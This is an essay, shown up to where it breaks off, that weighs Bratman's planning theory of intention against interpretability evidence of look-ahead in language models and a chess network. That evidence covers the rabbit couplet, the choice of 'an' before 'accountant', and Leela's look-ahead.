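# Can a Mechanism Within One Forward Pass Meet Bratman's Conditions on Intention?

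## Bratman's conditions on intention and what happens in one forward pass

The planning theory of intention, developed mainly by the philosopher Michael Bratman, is an account of what it is to intend to do something later. Suppose a woman decides over breakfast to drive to the library this afternoon. Her decision settles how she will spend the afternoon and raises further questions, such as whether the car has gas. When a friend proposes tennis at three, she declines without reconsidering her plan. Bratman holds that a state with these effects is neither a desire nor a prediction, and he sets out what such a state has to do.

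Bratman's theory can now be applied to language models, which are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. Researchers who study their internals have found that some of these models represent a word several steps before producing it, and that this representation affects the words in between. Whether it counts as an intention depends partly on what Bratman's conditions demand and partly on how much can happen in a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output.

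### Why an intention is more than a desire and a belief

The word "intention" covers an intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and the intentional action itself. In the 1960s the philosopher Donald Davidson tried to explain the last two without assuming a separate state of intending. On his view, a man raises his arm with the intention of hailing a cab if he wants a cab, believes that raising his arm will get him one, and raises it because of that desire and belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), intention for the future caused trouble for this account. Someone can intend to write a book review before opening the book, when there is no action yet for the desire and belief to explain. Davidson later accepted that this was a problem.

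Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, also rejects the reduction of intention to a cluster of desires and beliefs. On that view, the woman's intention to go to the library is just her wanting to go more than she wants to do anything else this afternoon, together with her expecting to go. But Bratman can rationally want both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today while knowing that he cannot do both, whereas intending to do both would be irrational. People also settle between options that attract them equally. If the woman's desires and beliefs favored the library and the museum equally, they could not by themselves explain why she now plans to go to the library.

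Predictions fall short in a different way. A runner may be sure that a marathon will wear down his sneakers, but he does not look for ways to wear them down or monitor the wear as he runs. When he intends to reach the track by nine, however, he works out how to get there and uses his beliefs about where the track is to guide him. This contrast matters for language models because their basic training consists of predicting text. A network could represent that the word "library" is coming much as the runner expects his sneakers to wear down.

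Bratman doubts that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it, though some philosophers, including Paul Grice and Gilbert Harman, held that it does. For example, a cyclist may plan to stop at the bookstore on the way home while knowing that he tends to go on autopilot once he is on the bike. He still plans to stop, even though he believes neither that he will nor that he won't.

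Bratman calls his 1984 case against the reduction "only indirect." He builds a theory that treats intentions as distinct states, and offers its plausibility as a reason to give up the alternative. This doesn't refute someone who thinks a sufficiently complicated desire could perform all the same functions. That gap matters less than it seems when examining a network, because one would have to find those functions there whatever the state that performs them should be called.

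More fundamentally, philosophers disagree about whether intending is a mental state at all. Michael Thompson and others argue that to intend an action is already to be in the process of doing it, even if only barely. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises several difficulties for this view. For example, a man who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn is no longer in the process of doing that. It is also hard to say what someone is in the process of doing when she intends to have either a drink with dinner or dessert after it, but not both. Most philosophers of action since Davidson changed his mind have treated intention as a state, and so does anyone who searches for intentions among a network's internal states.

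### Why agents with limited time make partial plans

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives two reasons why people need intentions as extra states, rather than just waiting and then doing whatever seems best. First, deliberation takes time and effort, so deciding early lets the woman's careful thought at breakfast shape what she does in a rushed afternoon. Second, people need to coordinate with others and with themselves at other times. Once the woman has decided, her friend can find another tennis partner, and she can leave her books by the door.

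These reasons apply beyond humans. Bratman developed a version for artificial agents in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988), which counts any agent, human or robot, as resource-bounded if it cannot perform arbitrarily large computations in constant time. The longer such an agent deliberates, the more likely it is that the world will change and its assumptions will no longer hold. A language model fits the definition of resource-bounded because it has a fixed number of layers and computes each new token in one pass through them, however hard the choice.

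The plans that help such agents are mostly partial. In one of the paper's examples, an agent decides to pick up a book at the bookstore but leaves open what route to take and which credit card to use. The paper's term for fixing an end while leaving some of the means open is structural partiality. Plans can also have gaps in time, as when someone has planned her day until mid-afternoon but hasn't decided what to do between then and fetching her child from school. Leaving details open saves effort, because nobody can foresee the details of the far future and much of the work of settling them now would be wasted. It also helps keep plans compatible. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan merely to buy the book.

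Bratman illustrates how the parts work together with the example of a flight home. He intends to fly to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the limousine before he compares any options. Ordinary desires and beliefs come in only when he chooses between the remaining options, a cab and a bus, by weighing speed and convenience against cost.

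A Metapsychology reviewer of Bratman's later essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, says plans differ from intentions in scale, since plans cover meaningful stretches of time and need sub-plans. A look-ahead of a few words is very short by that measure. But none of Bratman's conditions sets a minimum length, so brevity alone does not stop a state from being an intention.

### The five tests

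Bratman groups the conditions a little differently from one work to the next. For comparing them with evidence about networks, five tests cover the ground:

1. Settling what to do: the agent treats the question as closed and reasons from the answer.
2. Stability: the agent is disposed not to reopen the question unless something relevant changes.
3. Means-end coherence: the agent settles, in time, on the means that she believes her end requires.
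4. Consistency: all of the agent's intentions could succeed together in a world where her beliefs are true.
5. Filtering: existing intentions keep incompatible options out of deliberation.

Under test 1, the woman may think about parking on the assumption that she will be at the library. Under test 2, she must reconsider her decision if she learns that the library is closed today, since she cannot rationally intend what she believes to be impossible. Learning of one more reason to go gives her no cause to reconsider. Bratman calls resistance to reconsideration "a defining feature of intention," and he stresses that it mostly works through habit rather than deliberation about whether to reconsider.

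Test 3 needs a more exact statement, because partial plans would otherwise fail it from the moment they formed. An agent is means-end incoherent at a time *t* if all of the following hold at *t*:

- She intends *E*.
- She believes that *E* requires *M*.
- She believes that *M* will come about only if she settles on *M* now.
- She does not intend *M*.

At breakfast the woman can leave the question of the car open. But if she believes that her brother will take it unless she claims it by noon, leaving the question open at noon would make her incoherent. The third clause also exempts steps the agent will take without specifically intending them. Bratman's example is a skilled basketball player who intends to shoot a jump shot and knows that he will have to stop on his left foot to do it, but need not form any intention about the foot. *M* may also be a choice among several means, in which case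 the agent has to settle on one of them.

Consistency comes in a weaker and a stronger version. Let *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ be everything that the agent intends, let *B* be the conjunction of everything that she believes, and read ◇ as "it is possible that":

- Weak consistency: ◇(*A*₁ ∧ … ∧ *A*ₙ)
- Strong consistency: ◇(*A*₁ ∧ … ∧ *A*ₙ ∧ *B*)

Test 4 uses the strong version, which presupposes that her beliefs are consistent with each other. It applies to her whole set of intentions at once, so three errands may violate it even though any two would fit into the afternoon. It does not require her to believe that she will succeed, so the forgetful cyclist passes. Bratman adds that the demand holds other things being equal, and he admits that this rough account of possibility hides difficulties, such as those that arise when someone doesn't know that two names refer to the same thing.

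Filtering differs from consistency in that it concerns how an agent reaches her intentions, not just whether the resulting set is consistent. Someone who evaluates the tennis match, the museum and a trip to the coast, and then rejects each because it clashes with her plan to go to the library, has consistent intentions but no working filter. She has also used the time that the plan should have saved her. In the design that Bratman and colleagues propose, a compatibility filter removes clashing options before deliberation, and a separate override lets certain problems and opportunities through, which reopens the existing plan for reconsideration.

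One further role, guiding action, has no number. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) says that prior plans settle practical issues, pose problems of means, filter solutions and guide action. Guidance is part of the theory, but it is a poor test of intention because a state can guide action without being an intention to reach the goal in question. Bratman argues this from the case of a video-game player who aims at two targets at once.

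### Dispositions and norms

Bratman describes his method as setting out a network of "regularities and norms," and each test can be read as either. For consistency, the regularity is an observable disposition: he wrote in 1984 that an agent who notices a clash among her intentions will generally try to revise them. He also wrote that holding on to clashing intentions exposes her to criticism as irrational, which is a norm that applies to her when the disposition fails.

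| Test | As a disposition of the state | As a norm on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Settling | Weighing stops, and later reasoning starts from the choice | She should reason from the decision or else reopen it |
| 2. Stability | The state persists by default | She should not reconsider without adequate cause |
| 3. Means-end coherence | The state prompts a search for means | She should settle on necessary means in time |
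| 4. Consistency | Clashes tend to lead to revision | She should not keep intentions that cannot all succeed |
| 5. Filtering | Incompatible options tend not to reach deliberation | Incompatible options are inadmissible while the plan stands |

The norms Bratman lists are consistency, means-end coherence and stability. Reading settling and filtering normatively extends his view slightly, although he does call an option that fails the filter "inadmissible".

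The normative and dispositional readings do not always apply to the same cases. A man who intends to file his taxes but never looks for the forms violates a norm, and the criticism makes sense only because he has the intention. If he never had any tendency to find the forms, though, one would begin to doubt that he intended to file. Calendar software can block double bookings with perfect regularity, but if one slipped through, people would call it a bug rather than a failure of rationality. So finding the right disposition in a network does not establish whether anything there is subject to a norm.

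The norms concern how attitudes fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* separates this from the question of whether a person has good reason to hold an attitude. A burglar who intends to rob the library and buys a crowbar in time is means-end coherent, even if he has no good reason to rob it. Why people should be coherent in this way is an open question, which Bratman takes up in *Rational Planning Agency* (2017). His 1984 answer for consistency was pragmatic. People form intentions largely to coordinate, and intentions that cannot all succeed make coordination harder. In the abstract of a lecture at Lund University (2016), he also sorts the norms by time. Consistency and means-end coherence apply at a moment, while stability applies across moments. This difference matters for a state that may exist for only a fraction of a second.

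### From a prompt to four more words

A language model works on tokens, which are short stretches of text such as a word or part of a word. For each token the network keeps a list of numbers called a hidden state, and it updates the list layer by layer. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied a model with 64 layers. Leaving some details aside, each layer adds two things to the hidden state *h* at a given position:

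*h*(layer ℓ) = *h*(layer ℓ − 1) + attention + MLP

Attention brings in information from that position and earlier ones. The MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. The forward pass ends after the last layer, when the network converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

Suppose the prompt is "This afternoon I will" and the model continues with "drive to the library." If each word is one token, the four new words take four passes:

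| Pass | New input | Already stored | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | This afternoon I will | nothing | drive |
| 2 | drive | This afternoon I will | to |
| 3 | to | This afternoon I will drive | the |
| 4 | the | This afternoon I will drive to | library |

The probabilities from pass 1 might be 0.4 for "drive," 0.2 for "walk," 0.1 for "stay," and small amounts for thousands of other tokens. The network's work stops there. A separate, simple procedure called sampling then picks one token, either by drawing at random according to the probabilities or by always taking the most likely token (greedy decoding). With random draws, the same pass can lead to "drive" on one occasion and "stay" on another. The chosen token then becomes part of the input for the next pass. A ten-word line of verse therefore takes at least ten passes, and more if some words consist of several tokens.

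The column of stored material refers to the cache. In each layer, attention computes a key and a value for every position. The key determines which later positions will draw on this one, and the value is the information they receive. A new position computes a query, compares it with all the keys so far, and takes in a mixture of the values, weighted by how well each key matches. Since information only flows from earlier positions to later ones, the keys and values for "This afternoon I will" stay the same however the sentence continues. The program can therefore store them instead of computing them again.

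The text so far fully determines what the cache holds, though the cache is still in a sense a memory that might contain an intention. If the program discarded the cache after every pass and reprocessed the whole text, the probabilities would be the same apart from rounding. They would also be the same if a person had typed "drive" by hand. Sen Sharma and colleagues use this when they write the first part of a program into the model's answer themselves and then study what the model does next.

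Information also has to move up through the layers as it moves along the text. What a network computes at layer 40 for one token can enter the computation for a later token only at layer 41 or above. A state updated at every token would therefore rise by a layer each time and soon run out of layers. In the 64-layer model, Sen Sharma and colleagues could extract a description of the model's next sub-task only after layer 40, which leaves room for 24 such steps, yet signs of the sub-task persisted well past 30 tokens. They propose that the model keeps recomputing the sub-task from the instructions in the prompt and the progress visible in the text. In support, they swapped between two prompts the stored keys and values that 250 attention components used for the instructions, and the model switched to the other prompt's next sub-task about 94 percent of the time. The layer limit rules out a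 running state that passes from token to token, but the computation for a late token can still draw directly on an early one, at any distance, in a single step.

The same paper is one of the few to apply Bratman directly to language models. It uses a shorter list of conditions, requiring that the state precede the action, allow different ways of carrying it out, and last while the action is in progress. These conditions relate to settling and stability but omit means-end coherence, consistency and filtering.

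### Two senses of "within one forward pass"

Suppose that during pass 1, at the word "will," the network already represents "library," three passes before that word appears, and that this representation raises the probability of "drive." The representation may have no further effect, in which case it is *confined* to the pass. Its traces in the cache may instead help to produce "library" in pass 4, in which case it was *computed* in one pass and continued to have effects after that pass ended. Or pass 4 may build a new representation of "library" from the words on the page, without using the old one. From outside, the last two cases would look the same. Telling them apart takes an intervention, such as altering the stored keys and values at "will" and seeing whether the fourth word changes.

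A state "within one forward pass" can be either *confined* to that pass or merely *computed* in it, leaving traces for later passes, and the five tests apply very differently to the two. A confined state cannot show stability, because there is no later moment at which the question could be reopened or left closed. It could prompt a search for means, or keep options out of consideration, only in the layers that remain above it. Settling and consistency at least make sense for such a state. All five tests can be applied to a state that leaves traces, although anything it does over time depends on other passes too. A scaffolded agent, which runs a language model in a loop with tools and stored text, can also make a plan last by writing it down and reading it again.

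## Evidence that networks represent a future step and steer towards it

Researchers can test whether a network relies on an early representation of a later word by changing that representation and seeing whether the text changes. They have done this with rhymes and answers to simple questions, and have run similar experiments on chess moves. The text experiments measure both forward and backward planning. *Forward planning* is forming, at an early position, a representation that helps cause a later target word. *Backward planning* is using that representation to choose the words that lead up to the target. A network could plan forward without planning backward. For example, it might represent "rabbit" from the start of a line and still write a line in which "rabbit" makes no sense.

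### The rabbit couplet

The best-known case comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied one of its own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The results are for a small model, now two years old, that Anthropic released in October 2024.

The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." With greedy decoding, the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing nearly the whole line before picking a word that rhymed and made sense.

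A network's individual units are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the model's MLPs. It has 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognizable thing, such as a word or a rhyme. They traced how the features affect each other and diagrammed the steps that may have led to a given word. The diagram describes the substitute rather than the model, so they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing or boosting features in the model itself.

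The diagram traced "rabbit" back to the line break after "grab it," before the second line began. There, features for the rhyming sound activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit." The "rabbit" features later helped promote that word at the end of the second line.

The interventions supported this. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model became much more likely to end the line with "habit," as in "His hunger was a powerful habit." When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a "green" feature from a different poem, "green" became a likely ending even though it doesn't rhyme. The same intervention had no effect at any other position, which is evidence about where the model holds the plan while it writes.

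The middle of the line also changed, which is the evidence for backward planning. According to the diagram for "like," the "rabbit" features at the line break activated features for comparisons, which promoted "like." With "rabbit" suppressed, the model produced a transition that suited "habit."

Lindsey and colleagues then injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. Some of the new lines lead up to their last word well, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green," which followed a first line about moonlight. Others barely lead up to it, such as "who tried to be helpful and green," from a poem about a bot. Both lines count as successes, so the 70 percent mainly measures forward planning, meaning how well the feature controls the ending.

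The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their substitute for the model missed some features or the model does not always plan. Their diagrams gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from these successes. Outsiders cannot inspect the model, so later work has used open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

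### One representation, two effects

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the couplet result into a definition. (Ameisen had also worked on the couplet study.) They call planning "latent" when it happens inside the network rather than in written text. Given an input of *n* tokens, a model engages in latent planning only if it has a representation of a target *t* that meets two conditions:

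- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* > 1.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to output a context that licenses *t*, meaning words that *t* fits.

An earlier workshop version, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, presents this as a definition of planning "in one forward pass."

Requiring *k* > 1 excludes a model that is merely choosing its next token. Requiring a cause excludes much of the earlier evidence, which came from probes, small classifiers trained to read information off a network's hidden states. If a model is writing out 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of the coming tokens, but continuing the series takes no planning.

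The second condition is more demanding. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin" at the word "Texas." If removing that representation stopped "Austin" from appearing later, this would be forward planning without backward planning, because the model could predict the next word, "is," without knowing the capital.

In Bratman's terms, a representation that meets both conditions guides action, but that alone does not make it an intention.

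### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test requires looking only one word ahead. A model is given "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to continue the sentence. The natural continuation is "an accountant," but the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun that determines which is correct. They ran the test on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-3 models, in sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

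| Parameters | Choosing "a" or "an" | Features for the coming noun | Unsteered couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–1.7 billion | Always "a" | Seldom active | Fail to rhyme more often than larger models |
| 4–8 billion | Reliable on "a"; better on "an" as size grows | Far fewer active when the model wrongly writes "a" | Over 70% loose rhymes at 8 billion |
| 14 billion | Over 80% correct on both | Many active whether it succeeds or fails | About 60% exact rhymes, 80% loose |

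(A loose rhyme matches only the vowel, as in "craze" and "page.")

The features in the third column respond to the word itself, such as "accountant," wherever it occurs. To check that they affect the choice of article, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero in cases a model had got right, and performance on "an" fell. They also multiplied the features by five in cases a model had got wrong, and performance on "an" rose sharply. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Neither intervention changed performance on "a" much, probably because "a" is more common and a model can get it right by default.

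When the researchers boosted the noun features while holding all of the model's other features fixed, the benefit largely disappeared. The noun features must therefore work partly through intermediate steps, such as features that promote "an." This is evidence against the objection that no planning is involved because "accountant" and "an" simply go together, so that anything representing "accountant" directly raises the probability of "an."

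Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as one word that spans several tokens. Hanna and Ameisen respond with a second task, in which the prompt "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should be followed by "is" because one dog remains. The model is much less likely to have stored "is 1 dog left" as a single unit. The results were weaker on a third task, which tested Spanish articles.

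The dog example also shows that one kind of planning can occur without the other. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the answer and still write "there are 1 dog."

### Qwen-3's couplets

Rhyming couplets require looking further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and had each Qwen-3 model complete the couplets. In the larger models, they found a mechanism that looks more like improvisation than like Claude's advance planning of "rabbit". The model starts the second line with little planning. As the line nears its end, features that detect this cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

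The researchers then tested whether the rhyme features at the end of the first line already steer the second. They multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and those for a new sound by 7. The two largest models produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, or up to 60 percent counting loose rhymes. This is reasonable evidence of forward planning, since even the largest model rhymed exactly only 60 percent of the time without this intervention.

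Steering also changed the intermediate words, but this alone doesn't show that the new words help the line reach the new rhyme. Suppose the original line was heading for "laid" and steering redirected it to a rhyme with "night." If the model plans backward, the new line should lead to a rhyme with "night" better than the original does. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both lines and let the model fill it in while they kept steering towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line. When they stopped steering, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time even after the new line. It did so almost 100 percent of the time after the original line, but that figure is inflated because they had selected lines that already rhymed.

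Some local planning did appear in ordinary prose. In a small minority of couplets, the researchers found features that promoted a specific word, such as "night," before the model reached it. They used these features to steer the openings of 100 children's stories. Larger models more often included the word and built a suitable phrase around it, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream." But few outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the context to it, and the results depended heavily on the strength of the steering.

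### Twenty-three models and a regeneration test

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for a simpler method that would work on many models. They tested 23 open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They define forward and backward planning similarly, but the target can be a whole rhyme family, such as words ending in "-ight," rather than a specific word.

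Instead of training a substitute with interpretable features, they compared averages. To steer from lines that rhyme with "wing" towards lines that rhyme with "light," they computed

*v* = 1.5 × (average *h* for "-ight" lines − average *h* for "-ing" lines),

where *h* is the hidden state at the same layer and position near the end of the first line. They then added *v* to the hidden state at that single position and let the model write. Each average came from 85 lines, and the researchers tested the result on 20 other lines, with 50 completions of each.

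In one example, the first line ended in "a bird's wing" and Gemma 2 continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing." After steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light." Across the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the models rhymed without steering, except in two small models that rhymed poorly even without it.

Maar and colleagues invented a regeneration test for backward planning. In one example, a model wrote the line "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick." The researchers delete the first line of the couplet and the word "trick," then ask the model to supply an ending. The prompt no longer indicates that the line has to rhyme, so if the model often still produces a rhyme for "brick," the words before the blank must favor one. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, which the researchers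 estimated from how often a rhyme family turned up at the end of lines written for other rhymes. Lines written while a model was steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme nearly as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

The researchers also repeated the test of articles with 20 pairs of nouns, such as "eye" and "heart." When they steered the models at the end of a question towards a noun that begins with a consonant, all 23 models wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. Larger models generally planned more, as did models further trained to follow instructions.

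Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, beginning with models of 1 billion parameters. Their rhyme evidence for this is weaker than it may seem. Steering worked in every model at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers. Changing the hidden state there may have the same effect as replacing that word in the prompt, for example "wing" with "light". A model that chose its rhyme only on reaching the rhyming word would also respond to this, because its choice would depend on the sound that the steering had changed. Steering at the line break is better evidence, since a line break has no sound, but it worked well in only two models, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion.

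In the smaller of these, the researchers traced the effect of the line break into later passes. Two attention components read from the end of the first line while the model was writing the second. Copying only those components' steered outputs into an unsteered run reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the steering effect in four couplets. In this model at least, later passes use the representation computed at the line break. The answers to questions depended on different components, so the model does not seem to have one general planning mechanism.

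### Preparing for later words or leaving breadcrumbs

Hidden states may contain information about later words even if the network does not prepare for those words. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu et al., 2024) distinguishes two explanations for this information. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something at the current position because it will be useful later, even if it does not help with the next token. In *breadcrumbs*, the network computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information turns out to help later too. For instance, a network writing about a shipwreck needs to represent the sea to choose its next word, and this also helps it choose a word ten tokens later.

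To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues used myopic training, which removes a network's incentive to prepare at one position for tokens beyond the next one. A network that relies on pre-caching should perform worse when trained this way. Models the size of GPT-2 showed little sign of pre-caching, which favored the breadcrumbs explanation. But pre-caching became more important with scale and was no longer negligible in larger models.

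Later tests on ordinary text have mostly supported the breadcrumbs account. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that, in Gemma 2, linear maps trained to predict tokens up to five positions ahead relied less on features that showed signs of pre-caching than on those that directly served the next token. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on a large, general collection of text and found that accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

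In Ma and Rui's couplets, however, probes at the line break predicted the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens later on average, far better than they predicted ordinary text at that distance. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), which examined models trained on artificial problems, also found that how far ahead a network's computation carries information depends on the task. The computation before the first output was informative mainly about the next few tokens when the task was to produce strings that obeyed a grammar, but it remained informative about tokens further along when the task was to find a path.

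Breadcrumbs may explain most of what a probe can read from everyday prose, but that doesn't settle whether a network plans. Wu and colleagues ask whether a representation helps with the next token, whereas Hanna and Ameisen ask whether it helps *because of a later one*. The "accountant" feature helps to choose the next token, "an," so it need not count as pre-caching. But it helps only because "accountant" is coming, which makes it a clear case of backward planning. The "rabbit" features at the line break are harder to explain as breadcrumbs, because the word they helped to select, "like," was still several tokens away.

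### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess makes it easier to isolate what a single forward pass can do. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program, which tries out sequences of moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network without the search program. In one pass, the network takes a board position and outputs a probability for every legal move. It produces no written reasoning and keeps nothing from one position to the next, so any look-ahead must happen within the pass. Even so, the network plays at a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess.

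The researchers began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have a single winning move. They kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not, because these were the most likely to require looking ahead. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. A network that finds the first move by looking ahead should represent the third move as well.

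Leela's network keeps a separate hidden state for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could check whether h4 mattered. They altered the board slightly in a way that changed the best move, ran the network on the altered board, and copied one square's hidden state into a run on the original board. This technique is called *activation patching*. They measured its effect in log odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct first move. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. They also patched the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the first move's destination and the altered square, and this reduced the log odds by only 0.55.

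Jenner and colleagues then looked for how this information reaches the first move. One attention component in layer 12 often passed it from the third move's destination square to the first move's. The component has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting the single relevant weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero. A simple probe also identified where the third move would land with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a network with random weights, so most of the accuracy depended on the network's training.

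This is the chess version of backward planning, because a representation of a later move helps select an earlier one. Jenner and colleagues claim only that this happens in some positions. They chose hard puzzles that the network gets right, and they didn't test whether it compares alternative lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it processes more than one line, though its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

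Another follow-up shows that look-ahead can find the right move without determining what the network plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles, nearly half ending in checkmate, in which a middle layer favored the correct move but the final output did not. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Information about the third move affected the probability of the correct first move, and a probe could decode the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles.

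The network failed on these puzzles because its last layers increasingly favored safe moves, while 87 percent of the puzzles called for a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues steered it to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering led it to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had previously solved.

In the puzzles the network failed, its representation of the winning line made the right move more likely, but a general preference for safety outweighed it. An ordinary desire behaves this way when a stronger one competes with it. On Bratman's account, an agent who intended the sacrifice would no longer be weighing it against a quiet move.

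### Where the methods disagree

The experiments show that some networks represent a later step and that this representation affects earlier steps. Their results differ on how common this is in language models, partly because each method detects something different.

Probes are the most lenient test of whether a network represents a future step. Ma and Rui tested 14 models from three families and found that in the larger ones, a probe could read rhyme information from the line break. They then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This reliably changed the rhyme only in Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. The others, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, continued to rely on the rhyming word itself. So information about a coming rhyme can be present at a position without the network using it from there, and size alone does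 not explain which networks use it.

Attempts to repeat the rabbit experiment on very small models have had mixed results. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) injected word features into models with 1 and 2 billion parameters and found that this worked at essentially one position, as in Claude. In one poem, it raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 46 percent. That position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word. The result therefore does not meet Hanna and Ameisen's condition that *k* be greater than 1, and it looks more like choosing a word than planning for one. Jacopin's July 2026 correction reported that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in these models.

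Jacopin tried six other methods on the larger of the two models, including steering vectors much like those of Maar and colleagues, but none ever produced the target rhyme. Maar and colleagues succeeded with steering vectors in models of similar size. Jacopin used four-line poems rather than couplets, but nobody has shown that this explains the different results.

The most important conflict for the question of intention concerns backward planning. Maar and colleagues found it in every model, including Qwen-3, while Hanna and Ameisen found little of it in Qwen-3's couplets. However, they tested for it differently. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and tested whether the remaining text favored the right rhyme more than chance. A line could pass because of its last few words, since "bathed in a golden" leads naturally to "light." Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on and tested whether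 the new line added to its effect. If steering alone was enough to determine the ending, even a well-prepared line could have added little. Both results are compatible with models that prepare for a rhyme over the last few words but rarely from the start of the line.

Steering experiments in general also show only that a network responds to a representation that researchers insert, often at several times its natural strength. The network may not rely on such a representation when left alone, a doubt that Ma and Rui raise about their own result. Removing something the network computed for itself gives more convincing evidence. The best evidence of this kind is the loss of "an" when Hanna and Ameisen deleted the noun features, the switch from "rabbit" to "habit," and the single attention weight in Leela. But the "an" result involves looking ahead only one word, the "rabbit" result comes from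 a model that outsiders cannot examine, and Leela does not use language.

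## Whether the network settles on one option or leans towards several

When Claude 3.5 Haiku reached the end of the carrot couplet's first line, features for "rabbit" were already active, and they shaped the line that followed. But a network that learned to write by predicting text might represent "rabbit" only because the word is likely to come up. We have to rule out this possibility before asking whether the model had settled on "rabbit".

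### Reading a poem and writing one

Forecasts and intentions differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief or forecast should match the world, while the point of an intention is to change the world to match it. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, gives an example in *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge should drop the belief on finding none, but someone who intends there to be beer in the fridge should go and buy some. When a model writes a poem, the relevant part of the world is the text.

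Finding information about later words inside a network does not reveal the information's direction of fit, because a good forecast would contain it too. For example, *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* reports that simple probes on a model's processing of the prompt can predict how long its response will be and which multiple-choice answer it will end with. Interventions provide better evidence, because altering a mere forecast should make it wrong without changing the text. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "green," the text often changed to match.

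However, that experiment only covers a model that is writing. If a user instead pastes in a human poet's finished couplet, with the same first line and a second line ending in "habit," the network processes the whole couplet before producing anything. The "rabbit" features become active again at the line break, because the preceding text is the same and later words cannot affect the hidden state there. This time they cannot shape the second line, because the poet has already written it. The network can still compute next-word probabilities at every position, but the program uses none of them until the prompt ends. In this case, the "rabbit" features represent only a wrong guess about what the poet would write.

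So the same state works as a forecast when the model reads and directs the text when the model writes. In a chat, markers show whose turn it is, so the text before the line break would differ slightly between the two cases, and a network could learn to treat them differently. Williams likewise thinks that a representation's role may depend on whether the model is processing a prompt or generating text. A human reader, by contrast, can guess how a poet will end a line without being disposed to write that ending herself.

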